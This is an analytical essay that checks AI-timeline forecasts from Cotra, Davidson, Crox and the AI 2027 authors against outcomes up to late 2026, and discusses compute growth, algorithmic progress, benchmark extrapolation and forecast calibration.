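| Central | AI can automate 10% or more of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 | Nobody has measured this |
| Central | AI can automate 20% or more by the end of 2026 | Nobody has measured this |
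| Aggressive | AI beats or saturates benchmarks from 2024 or earlier by about the end of 2025 | Wrong for FrontierMath |
| Aggressive | Revenue grows 10x or more in 2025 | Wrong overall, about right for Anthropic |
| Aggressive | AI can automate all tasks by the end of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Conservative | Each company spends at most a few billion dollars a year on training hardware | Probably too low already |

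The revenue figure comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which put frontier companies' revenue at around $20 billion in late 2025, growing about 4.1x a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year. Crox deserves only modest credit for the central prediction, because the top of his range is more than three times the bottom and anyone extending the existing trend would have made a prediction within it.

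His forecast for compute was closer than Davidson's but still too low. In his combined re-run, the leading model of 2025 used about ten times GPT-4's training compute. Three years of growth at Davidson's original 1.9x a year would have given seven times. Grok 4 actually used about 25 times GPT-4's compute.

Crox also expected the AI of 2027 to need data centres costing around $10 billion, and later conceded in a comment that they would very likely cost more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that went to serving customers, but if even 25% went to training and experiments, Anthropic was spending on them at a rate of about $10 billion a year, well above what Crox assumed in his conservative scenario. His late date could still be right for another reason, such as a larger effective FLOP gap.

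The two predictions about research tasks matter most, but the evidence is too loose to grade them. By Davidson's formula, automating 10% of tasks raises output by 11% to 37%. In surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as productive at coding in autumn 2025 and 4 times as productive in April 2026. The first figure implies that AI had automated 7% to 20% of their coding tasks, so the forecast of 10% looks reasonable if the staff judged their own productivity correctly. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, which implies 1% to 17% automation, though METR thought its figures were too low because the developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. For 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, privately estimated that AI multiplied research labour by 1.7. That implies 16% to 41% automation, which includes the predicted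 20% but rests on one person's judgement.

In Crox's central scenario, this automation barely changes the overall pace of progress in 2026 and 2027. The pace rises sharply only in 2028, when AI can do more than 80% of the research. On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence of an earlier acceleration. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If they are right, Crox's model underestimates how much partial automation speeds up research.

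Outsiders can't check that conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the most important data and that METR depends on the company for access. The report also measures progress by scores on well-specified tests. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

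The aggressive scenario failed, but its date for one of the benchmarks Crox named was less than a year early. That benchmark was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported a score of about 40% on the first three levels, far from saturation. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name had scored 98% on the harder fourth level.

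He was much less accurate about what such scores would mean for work. In the same scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. This is evidence against the aggressive scenario but very weak evidence against the central one, because the test covers one small research organisation and a model could fall short of its standard while still doing a fifth of the tasks well.

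Dropping the aggressive scenario, which made a prediction that failed, moves Crox's average date from 2030 to about 2031. Also dropping the conservative scenario, because companies have spent much more than it assumes, leaves 2027 to 2028. The case for dropping the conservative scenario is weaker, because only its assumption about spending has failed.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

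In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published grades for their 2025 predictions. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with their scenario. For example, if AI took 12 months to make eight months' worth of the scenario's progress, the pace would be 67%. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

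The 65% depends on how the authors combined the grades. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which would otherwise dominate the result. The difference suggests that their compute predictions were more accurate than the rest, as Crox's were.

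The lowest grade, 17%, went to the speed-up that AI gives to research. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, that the grade was low mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting level. They wrote the scenario before METR's trial with experienced developers came out, and assumed too large a speed-up for early 2025. They later estimated that AI reached that level only in late 2025. AI Futures Project therefore considers the grade arguably too harsh. Real growth from a lower starting point looks like almost no progress when compared with the original forecast. A grader could fairly count this as an error about early 2025, but the grade is a poor measure of how fast the speed-up was growing.

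The authors judged their own work and chose the categories, so an outside check is useful. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction dated August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Being one month late means progress ran at roughly 80% of the predicted pace, measured from the scenario's publication in April. The reviewer noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

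In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as a single figure. Progress may have sped up, but the authors also changed the test. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, and graded AI's effect on research inside companies separately from its effect outside them. They also left out China's computing budget for lack of data. The two totals therefore don't show how much of the increase came from faster progress.

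Their qualitative predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate than those for 2025. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as it does in the scenario, and the leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The authors' largest quantitative miss was public attention to AI, which they measured with a survey that showed no change.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is slower than *AI 2027* depicted but, if anything, ahead of Lifland's median forecast at the time. *AI 2027* used 2027 because its authors considered it the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the scenario's milestone for automating programming, was 2030. AI Futures Project calculates that at 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in 2028.

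### Later, then earlier again

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had nevertheless moved its forecasts later. With Lifland's settings, the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the growth of AI time horizons accelerated, or in September 2028 if it stayed exponential. The model released in December 2025 predicted December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the difference of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

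| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower future growth in developers' compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year |

The first row corrects a conceptual mistake in the old model, where AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of software progress indefinitely, even though ideas become harder to find. The old model also overestimated AI partway between present systems and a superhuman coder, and a bug caused about half of that difference. Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from time horizons at the 80% success rate growing more slowly than expected. The rest came mainly from changes to the model's structure and from expecting slower growth in its inputs, so the later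 date was not a reaction to disappointing AI.

In April 2026 the project moved its forecasts earlier, this time mostly because of new data. Its milestone was now AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project cites new results for models such as Claude Opus 4.6, a switch to METR's updated task set, and a shorter doubling time for the METR time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

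Part of the shorter doubling time may come from the switch to a new task set. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had tested on both sets and found that each doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one. At that rate, a doubling time of 5.5 months on the old set becomes 4.6 months on the new one for the same AI systems, which is close to Lifland's revised figure. The 95% interval is 1.02 to 1.39 doublings, so the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to enough to explain all of Kokotajlo's revision. The new task set may well be the better measure, but a forecaster who switches to it should not treat all of the faster trend as evidence of faster AI progress.

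The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier but added two other ways to estimate them, one from company revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The uplift method assumes that the speed-up in excess of one, *U* − 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate:

$$\text{months to wait} = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

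Here *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo uses a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The date depends heavily on whose measurement of present uplift is right. Using the Anthropic staff's figure of 4 and a doubling time of 3.6 months moves it to mid-2027. Using METR's lowest figure of 1.04 and Kokotajlo's doubling time moves it to spring 2030.

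Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting nearly the same date with the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three and already had a date in mind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

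Five days after METR's report from inside Anthropic, AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the probability that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described what was happening inside their companies.

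A forecaster can reasonably change direction between revisions. If a forecast already reflects everything its author knows, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. Kokotajlo's December forecast did not meet that standard. He mentioned private information that favoured earlier dates and wrote that he expected his next revision to be towards "somewhat shorter timelines", so by his own account his published median was probably too late.

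### Tests and ordinary work

Other forecasters also underestimated AI on well-defined tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In January 2026, Cotra made predictions for the year, and by early March her time-horizon forecast already looked too conservative, as she reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). That summer, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had also been wrong to doubt that AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

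Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches the opposite conclusion, using data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks at these companies than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than in either projection. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company where METR reported the doubled pace, so both findings could be true.

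Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* helps explain how forecasters can be too pessimistic about AI's performance on tests and too optimistic about its performance at work. It estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and automatically than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The horizon on easily checked software tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company work. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 21 to 24 months to grow that much. The choice of tasks can therefore shift a forecaster's estimate of how advanced AI is by about two years, which is more than the April 2026 revision shifted the dates.

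Naam argues that the gap between METR's tasks and company work is widening, while Redwood Research sees little sign that it is widening rapidly. A constant gap of a factor of two or three would delay a forecast based on METR's trend by only four to six months. If the gap is widening, progress on real work is slower than the trend, and the delay grows every year. Five months of data from one company can't settle this, but this kind of evidence could show that the newer forecasts are too early.

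Effective compute has grown about 2.7 times as fast, in orders of magnitude per year, as in Davidson's original settings. Progress since April 2025 has been 0.65 to 0.9 times as fast as in *AI 2027*. Davidson's settings were therefore too slow and *AI 2027* was too fast, but on a logarithmic scale the second error is less than half the size of the first. This comparison is rough, because the first figure covers only inputs and the second mixes benchmarks, revenue and research speed-ups. Still, newer data probably improved the near-term forecasts, and *AI 2027* probably overcorrected.

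The predicted dates have barely been tested. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance to an extreme acceleration by the end of 2026. If none comes, his forecast will score about 0.14 bits worse than one that had ruled it out, roughly the same small gap as between Cotra and Hobbhahn in 2025. Forecasters should learn much more by the end of 2027. By then, in Crox's central scenario, AI can automate half of AI research and outperforms people at almost any cognitive task that takes them less than a week. With Davidson's original settings, AI would still be about nine years from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive work.

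## Do the errors justify changing how models are calibrated?

A forecaster whose model made wrong predictions can update the input values, widen the ranges around them, or change the method. Justifying new values requires only better measurements of the same quantities. To justify wider ranges, the forecaster needs a record of outcomes falling outside the old ranges too often. Changing the method requires evidence that the old one would have failed even with the best inputs available at the time, or that a rival method predicted the same outcomes better.

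New values are easy to justify by these standards. The central estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress published since 2020 are all higher than Cotra's, though by different amounts. She gave each growth rate as a single number, so nobody can show that she set too narrow a range. Most of the argument has been about her method.

### Alexander's defence and two objections

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that Bio Anchors had the right structure but got the date wrong because of one badly estimated parameter. Progress since 2020 has come largely from compute, and researchers have been able to express algorithmic improvements as a multiple of compute, an approach he found unintuitive when Cotra proposed it.

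The simple re-run of Bio Anchors only partly supports Alexander. With a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, raising algorithmic progress to 3x a year left the date at 2049. The date changed only when the calculation also removed Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress. Cotra was therefore wrong about both the rate and the limit, and Alexander discusses only the rate.

The re-run also helps to explain an objection from the blogger Nostalgebraist that Alexander says he never entirely understood. Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would continue. In the re-run with her ceilings, spending and algorithms both reach their limits too early, so only the price of hardware determines the forecast date. Nostalgebraist was right about how the model behaved, at least for requirements of that size. He also complained, almost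 in passing, that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs, and gave algorithmic progress as an example.

Alexander also defends Cotra's averaging of the anchors, saying that the highest and lowest roughly cancel and leave the most plausible one near the middle. A critic replied in 2026 that averaging helps when several methods estimate the same quantity with independent noise. If five factors in a calculation are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of four to five. But this doesn't hold if one factor is unrelated to the quantity being estimated. The critic gave the example of the evolution anchor, in which most of the computation comes from nematode worms, and argued that if a forecaster includes an anchor that absurd, readers should also distrust the anchors that look reasonable.

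The evolution anchor distorted the early part of the forecast very little. It adds almost no probability before 2030, so dropping it and sharing its 10% weight among the other anchors would raise the probability for 2030 only from 7.7% to 8.6%. The critic's more general point still holds, because two extreme anchors can cancel each other out whether or not the anchors between them are good.

### Was biology a sound anchor?

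Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, attacked the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Forecasters can plot only the first, he says, and they can't estimate the other two from biology because brains and AI systems use computation differently. He notes that nobody would predict that advanced AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, even though a brain runs on about that much power.

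The comparison with watts is a good argument against the biological anchors, but not against using compute to forecast AI. Scaling laws relate a model's training compute to its performance, which is independent evidence that more compute helps. They don't show whether 10³⁵ FLOP is the right amount for transformative AI. Alexander can therefore be right that compute was a good measure of progress even if Yudkowsky is right that the biological numbers were arbitrary.

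Yudkowsky also informally backtested the assumption that the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years. If that were true, methods from before the transformer could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and methods from 2006 could have played professional-level Go with eight to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, both of which he thought implausible.

Later evidence supports Yudkowsky on GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9x compute saving from the transformer in small models, already well above two, and their extrapolation implies a saving of more than 100x at GPT-2's scale. Cotra could have run Yudkowsky's backtest in 2020. But the period he chose included the invention of the transformer, one of the largest in the field, and Cotra's starting point already included it. His backtest shows that a smooth halving time can fail badly across such an invention,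 but it doesn't estimate the rate of progress between inventions.

His own technical guess has not clearly done better. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated for a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander says the scaling laws have mostly held since. The guess is hard to grade because nobody has trained a model that large and developers have changed their methods.

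Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find approaches that needed less compute and that no estimate of steady algorithmic progress would capture. Alexander's 2026 critic thinks reasoning models are exactly this kind of change, while Alexander thinks their effect was too small to explain Cotra's error. If they were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as Gundlach and colleagues report, they would bring Cotra's date forward by about two and a half years. Davidson's allowance for running models longer moved his date by about five years. Either figure is a sizeable part of a 20-year error, but most of the error must have other causes.

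Defenders of Bio Anchors reply that it gives a very wide distribution, which critics treat as a prediction of 2050. Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that by the time developers can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit on the date. His own median was about 2060, but he knew people who had read the same report and arrived at medians 15 years away or less.

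The width of Cotra's forecast does matter. She gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would become affordable by 2030. If it arrives that year, that will be the kind of surprise a good forecaster should have about one time in 12. But Karnofsky's defence does not fit all of her report. Cotra considered treating her estimates as conservative and decided to treat them as roughly central, so critics had some reason to judge her forecast by its median.

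The argument resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky said that his critique looked clearly correct in retrospect and that "I don't know" would have been a better answer than Cotra's. Kokotajlo disagreed. He said he had changed each input in her spreadsheet to the value he believed and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must be choosing the inputs by intuition. Kokotajlo accepted that people often fit models to their intuitions, but said that working with Cotra's model had changed his own.

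Yudkowsky's worry about adjustable inputs also applies to later attempts to judge the anchors. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, and someone wants to know how much compute it took by 2020 standards. Over eight years, algorithmic progress of 6x a year gives a total about 4,400 times larger than progress of 2.1x a year. A defender of the anchors could choose the high rate and find that they were about right, while a critic could choose the low rate and find them thousands of times too high. Until researchers agree on the rate, even the arrival of transformative AI will not settle whether biology gave a good estimate. The evidence to 2025 is weaker still, since it mainly tests Cotra's growth rates, and Yudkowsky mainly objects to her estimate of the compute required.

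### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

The AI Futures Project views brain-based forecasting more favorably, saying in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the approach has a surprisingly good record. It says the early forecasts of the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have predicted. All three compared computers with the brain by operations per second and left out the compute needed for training. The table combines the paper's dates with the hardware estimates that Yudkowsky reports.

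| Forecast | Expected hardware | Date for advanced AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010 | 2010 | Hardware came in 2008, AI did not |
| Moravec, 1999 | – | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | Late 2020s | Hardware well behind, date open |
| Legg, about 2000 | – | Late 2020s | Open |

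Moravec's hardware forecast was almost exactly right, but his AI forecast was wrong. Kurzweil's date for AI may prove right, but he overestimated how much computing power $1,000 would buy. A large cluster of H100 chips costs some $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, and each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so $1,000 buys about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. If one operation counts as one FLOP, that is about a thousandth of what he expected. Chips sold for home computers are cheaper, but not a thousand times cheaper. So if advanced AI does arrive in the late 2020s, the reason won't be that $1,000 computers matched his estimate of the brain's computing power.

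The claim of a good record also depends on which forecasts people remember. Moravec's two dates are 30 years apart, so a generous judge can choose the one that looks better. Yudkowsky recalls another estimate from about 2006, which put the computation in all of evolution at around 10⁴³ operations and concluded that advanced AI was a long way off. If a dozen people make brain-based forecasts spread across several decades, a few will be close to the right date even if the method is worthless. A fair test would collect every such forecast made before, say, 2005 and compare each with other forecasts from the same year.

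The successful dates also have a simpler explanation. Yudkowsky cites a half-joking rule by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Someone following that rule would have forecast 2030 in 2000 and 2050 in 2020, without estimating anything about the brain. Cotra's median was also 2050. Karnofsky objected that actual forecasts fit the rule only loosely. He thought Moravec's first forecast was impressive for a prediction made decades ahead, even if transformative AI arrived around 2060, as he expected, and would look better still if it arrived between 2025 and 2040. Both judgements depend on a date that nobody knows yet, and people who expect AI in the late 2020s do so partly because of later models built on the same idea.

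### Ranges for the growth rates

Hobbhahn argues in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers for algorithmic progress and hardware prices when it should have used distributions that change over time. Alexander agrees that such distributions might have shown which inputs mattered most.

A rough calculation can compare the effect of a wider range with that of a better value. The first step is to use Cotra's inputs for spending and hardware, without her ceilings, to estimate how much effective compute a developer could afford in 2030 at different rates of algorithmic progress. The second is to find the year in which her original forecast reaches each amount and read the probability for that year off her curve.

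| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Effective FLOP in 2030 | Year in Cotra's original forecast | Probability by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2028 | 6% |
| 2.5 years | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 2030 | 8% |
| 15 months | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2033 | 12% |
| 7.6 months (3x a year) | 5 × 10³² | 2039 | 24% |

If Cotra had given half her weight in 2020 to a doubling time of 2.5 years and a quarter each to 15 months and five years, the average probability for 2030 would have risen from 7.7% to 8.4%. Using growth of 3x a year instead raises it to about 24%. A range centred on 2.5 years would therefore have left most of the error in place unless it gave substantial weight to doubling times well under a year.

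Davidson's results suggest the same. When he drew all his inputs at random from ranges, his date moved by only one year. Hobbhahn too kept the growth rates fixed in his calculations, so his improvement on Cotra also came from new values. He then made a rough allowance for things outside the model, such as wars, pandemics and unknown unknowns, which moved his median from 2036 to 2041, away from the earlier dates he later favoured.

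Other forecasters have also tended to treat uncertainty as a reason to expect delay. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, which called for distributions before Hobbhahn did, predicted that hardware prices would halve every three to four years or more slowly, but Epoch AI's later estimate implies a halving every 2.3 years. Lifland moved the *AI 2027* model's date from late 2028 to 2030 to allow for possible mistakes in the model, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. Adjusting for uncertainty in this way sometimes helps, but it moves the middle of the forecast later as well as widening the range.

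Drawing each growth rate separately would introduce a new error, because the rates are connected. If some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then slow growth in compute also means slower algorithmic progress. The uncertainty in total growth is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_A^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_C\,\sigma_A}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of each growth rate (*C* for compute and *A* for algorithms) and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the total is 0.28 when they are independent and 0.4 when they move together. Over ten years, that is the difference between 2.8 and four orders of magnitude. A model that draws the rates independently would make both very early and very late dates look too unlikely.

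### Looking for the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast changes when an input changes, so that forecasters can study the most important inputs first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that independent groups do this for influential compute-based models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes. Cotra did some of this herself. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text, and researchers directed and checked it.)

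Sensitivity analysis usually changes one input at a time, which would have missed her error. In the simple re-run, raising the rate of algorithmic progress alone does not move the date, and removing the ceiling alone moves it by two years. Changing both moves it by 16 years. An analyst who saw only the two separate results would have concluded that algorithms hardly mattered. Changing inputs in pairs would have revealed the error, but only if the analyst tried a rate as fast as 3x a year. Sensitivity analysis also can't measure the effect of something the forecasting model leaves out, such as the option of running an AI model for longer on each problem.

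Once Cotra knew the rate was important, she could have looked at more kinds of evidence. The sources she already had gave halving times of 16 months for images, 13 for optimisation software, 13 to 36 in Grace's survey, and about six and four months for two translation systems. If we use the middle of Grace's range, the median of the five is 13 months, which implies a 25-fold gain over five years. Cotra assumed about a fourfold gain, while the later estimates of 2.1x and 3x a year imply 41-fold and 243-fold gains. Using the 25-fold figure without lowering it would have removed roughly half of her error or more on a logarithmic scale, depending on which later estimate is right.

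Using several proxies also gives a forecaster more freedom to choose among them. Current estimates range from about 2x to 10x a year, depending partly on whether they include post-training, and someone who already expects AI soon can find a reason to prefer the higher ones. The estimates also aren't fully independent, since some of the same researchers worked on more than one. A forecaster who averages them as if they were independent will be too confident.

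### Testing on later data

Forecasters can also fit a model to data up to a certain year and test it on later data, but how well this would have worked depends on the year. The image results available in 2020 had followed a steady trend for seven years. A model fitted to the first five years would probably have predicted the last two well, making Cotra more confident in a rate that was too slow for language models. By 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu had estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months. Extending that rate to 2025 gives a 16-fold gain in three years, between the 9-fold and 27-fold gains implied by progress of 2.1x and 3x a year.

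With the same test, forecasters would have seen a problem with "AI and Compute" in 2020, when GPT-3 was already far below its trend. But more recent data doesn't always help, since the superforecasters of 2022 had two more years of evidence than Cotra and forecast spending much less accurately. No test of this kind can check the training requirement, because nobody has built transformative AI. Models that assume very different returns to research can also pass equally well. And if a forecaster keeps adjusting a model until it matches the 2025 data, that data can no longer be used to test it.

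The AI Futures Project proposes going further by estimating the compute needed for advanced AI from benchmarks instead of the brain. It argues that extrapolating METR's time horizons now gives better evidence. Cotra could not have done this in 2020, because the measure did not exist and GPT-2's two-second horizon would have provided only one data point.

By 2023 there was enough data for a crude extrapolation. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 and GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, in March 2023, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend to November 2025 predicts a horizon of about 75 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or perhaps 256 after its later correction. In less than three years, the extrapolation would have fallen a little over a year behind, so benchmark trends can underestimate progress too.

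Forecasters who use benchmark anchors still have to judge what level AI must reach. With time horizons doubling every four months, a tenfold error in the required horizon moves the forecast date by 13 months. With effective compute growing 11x to 12x a year, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves it by almost as much. Benchmarks have the advantage that plausible values for the required horizon cover far fewer orders of magnitude than the 22 or so in Bio Anchors, but the forecaster has to assume that progress on tests carries over to ordinary work. Sarma and colleagues also report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that AI systems score too high for the benchmark to measure further improvement.

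### Reasons for restraint

Five years of data is very little for judging how well a forecaster chooses ranges. Suppose someone gives 90% ranges for four independent inputs and one outcome falls outside. If the ranges are as good as claimed, the chance of exactly one miss is

$$4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 29\%$$

If the ranges really contain the outcome only half the time, the chance is

$$4 \times 0.5^4 = 25\%$$

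A single miss is almost equally likely whether a forecaster's ranges are well calibrated or too narrow, so it provides almost no evidence about whether to widen the other ranges. Two misses would favour ranges that are too narrow by nearly eight to one, but only if the misses had separate causes.

Cotra's errors on spending and algorithms may well share a cause. Developers spent less on the largest training run than she expected and much more on experiments, which probably helped them improve algorithms faster. If so, both errors came from misjudging how developers would divide their compute, and counting them as two failures would exaggerate the case against her method.

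Sarma and colleagues see stronger evidence in the fact that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. But the people behind all three watched the same few years of progress, and many of them read each other's forecasts. If progress slowed for two years, all three would probably move towards later dates. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has no resolved forecasts of advanced AI to calibrate any of these methods against.

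The period used to estimate a trend can matter as much as the forecasting method. Extending a seven-month doubling time for three years makes METR's time horizon about 35 times longer, while the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in 2026 makes it about 500 times longer. The recent trend may be the better guide if reasoning models permanently changed the pace, but it could also include a one-time gain from their introduction. Updating too narrowly can also make a forecast worse, as Cotra's 2022 correction to hardware prices did to her compute forecast for 2025.

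None of this justifies keeping the 2020 values, which would also be a choice. Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten against the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", treating doubts about a forecast as permission to assume that nothing unusual will happen. A forecaster unsure whether algorithms improve 2x or 6x a year still has good evidence against the old value of 1.3x.
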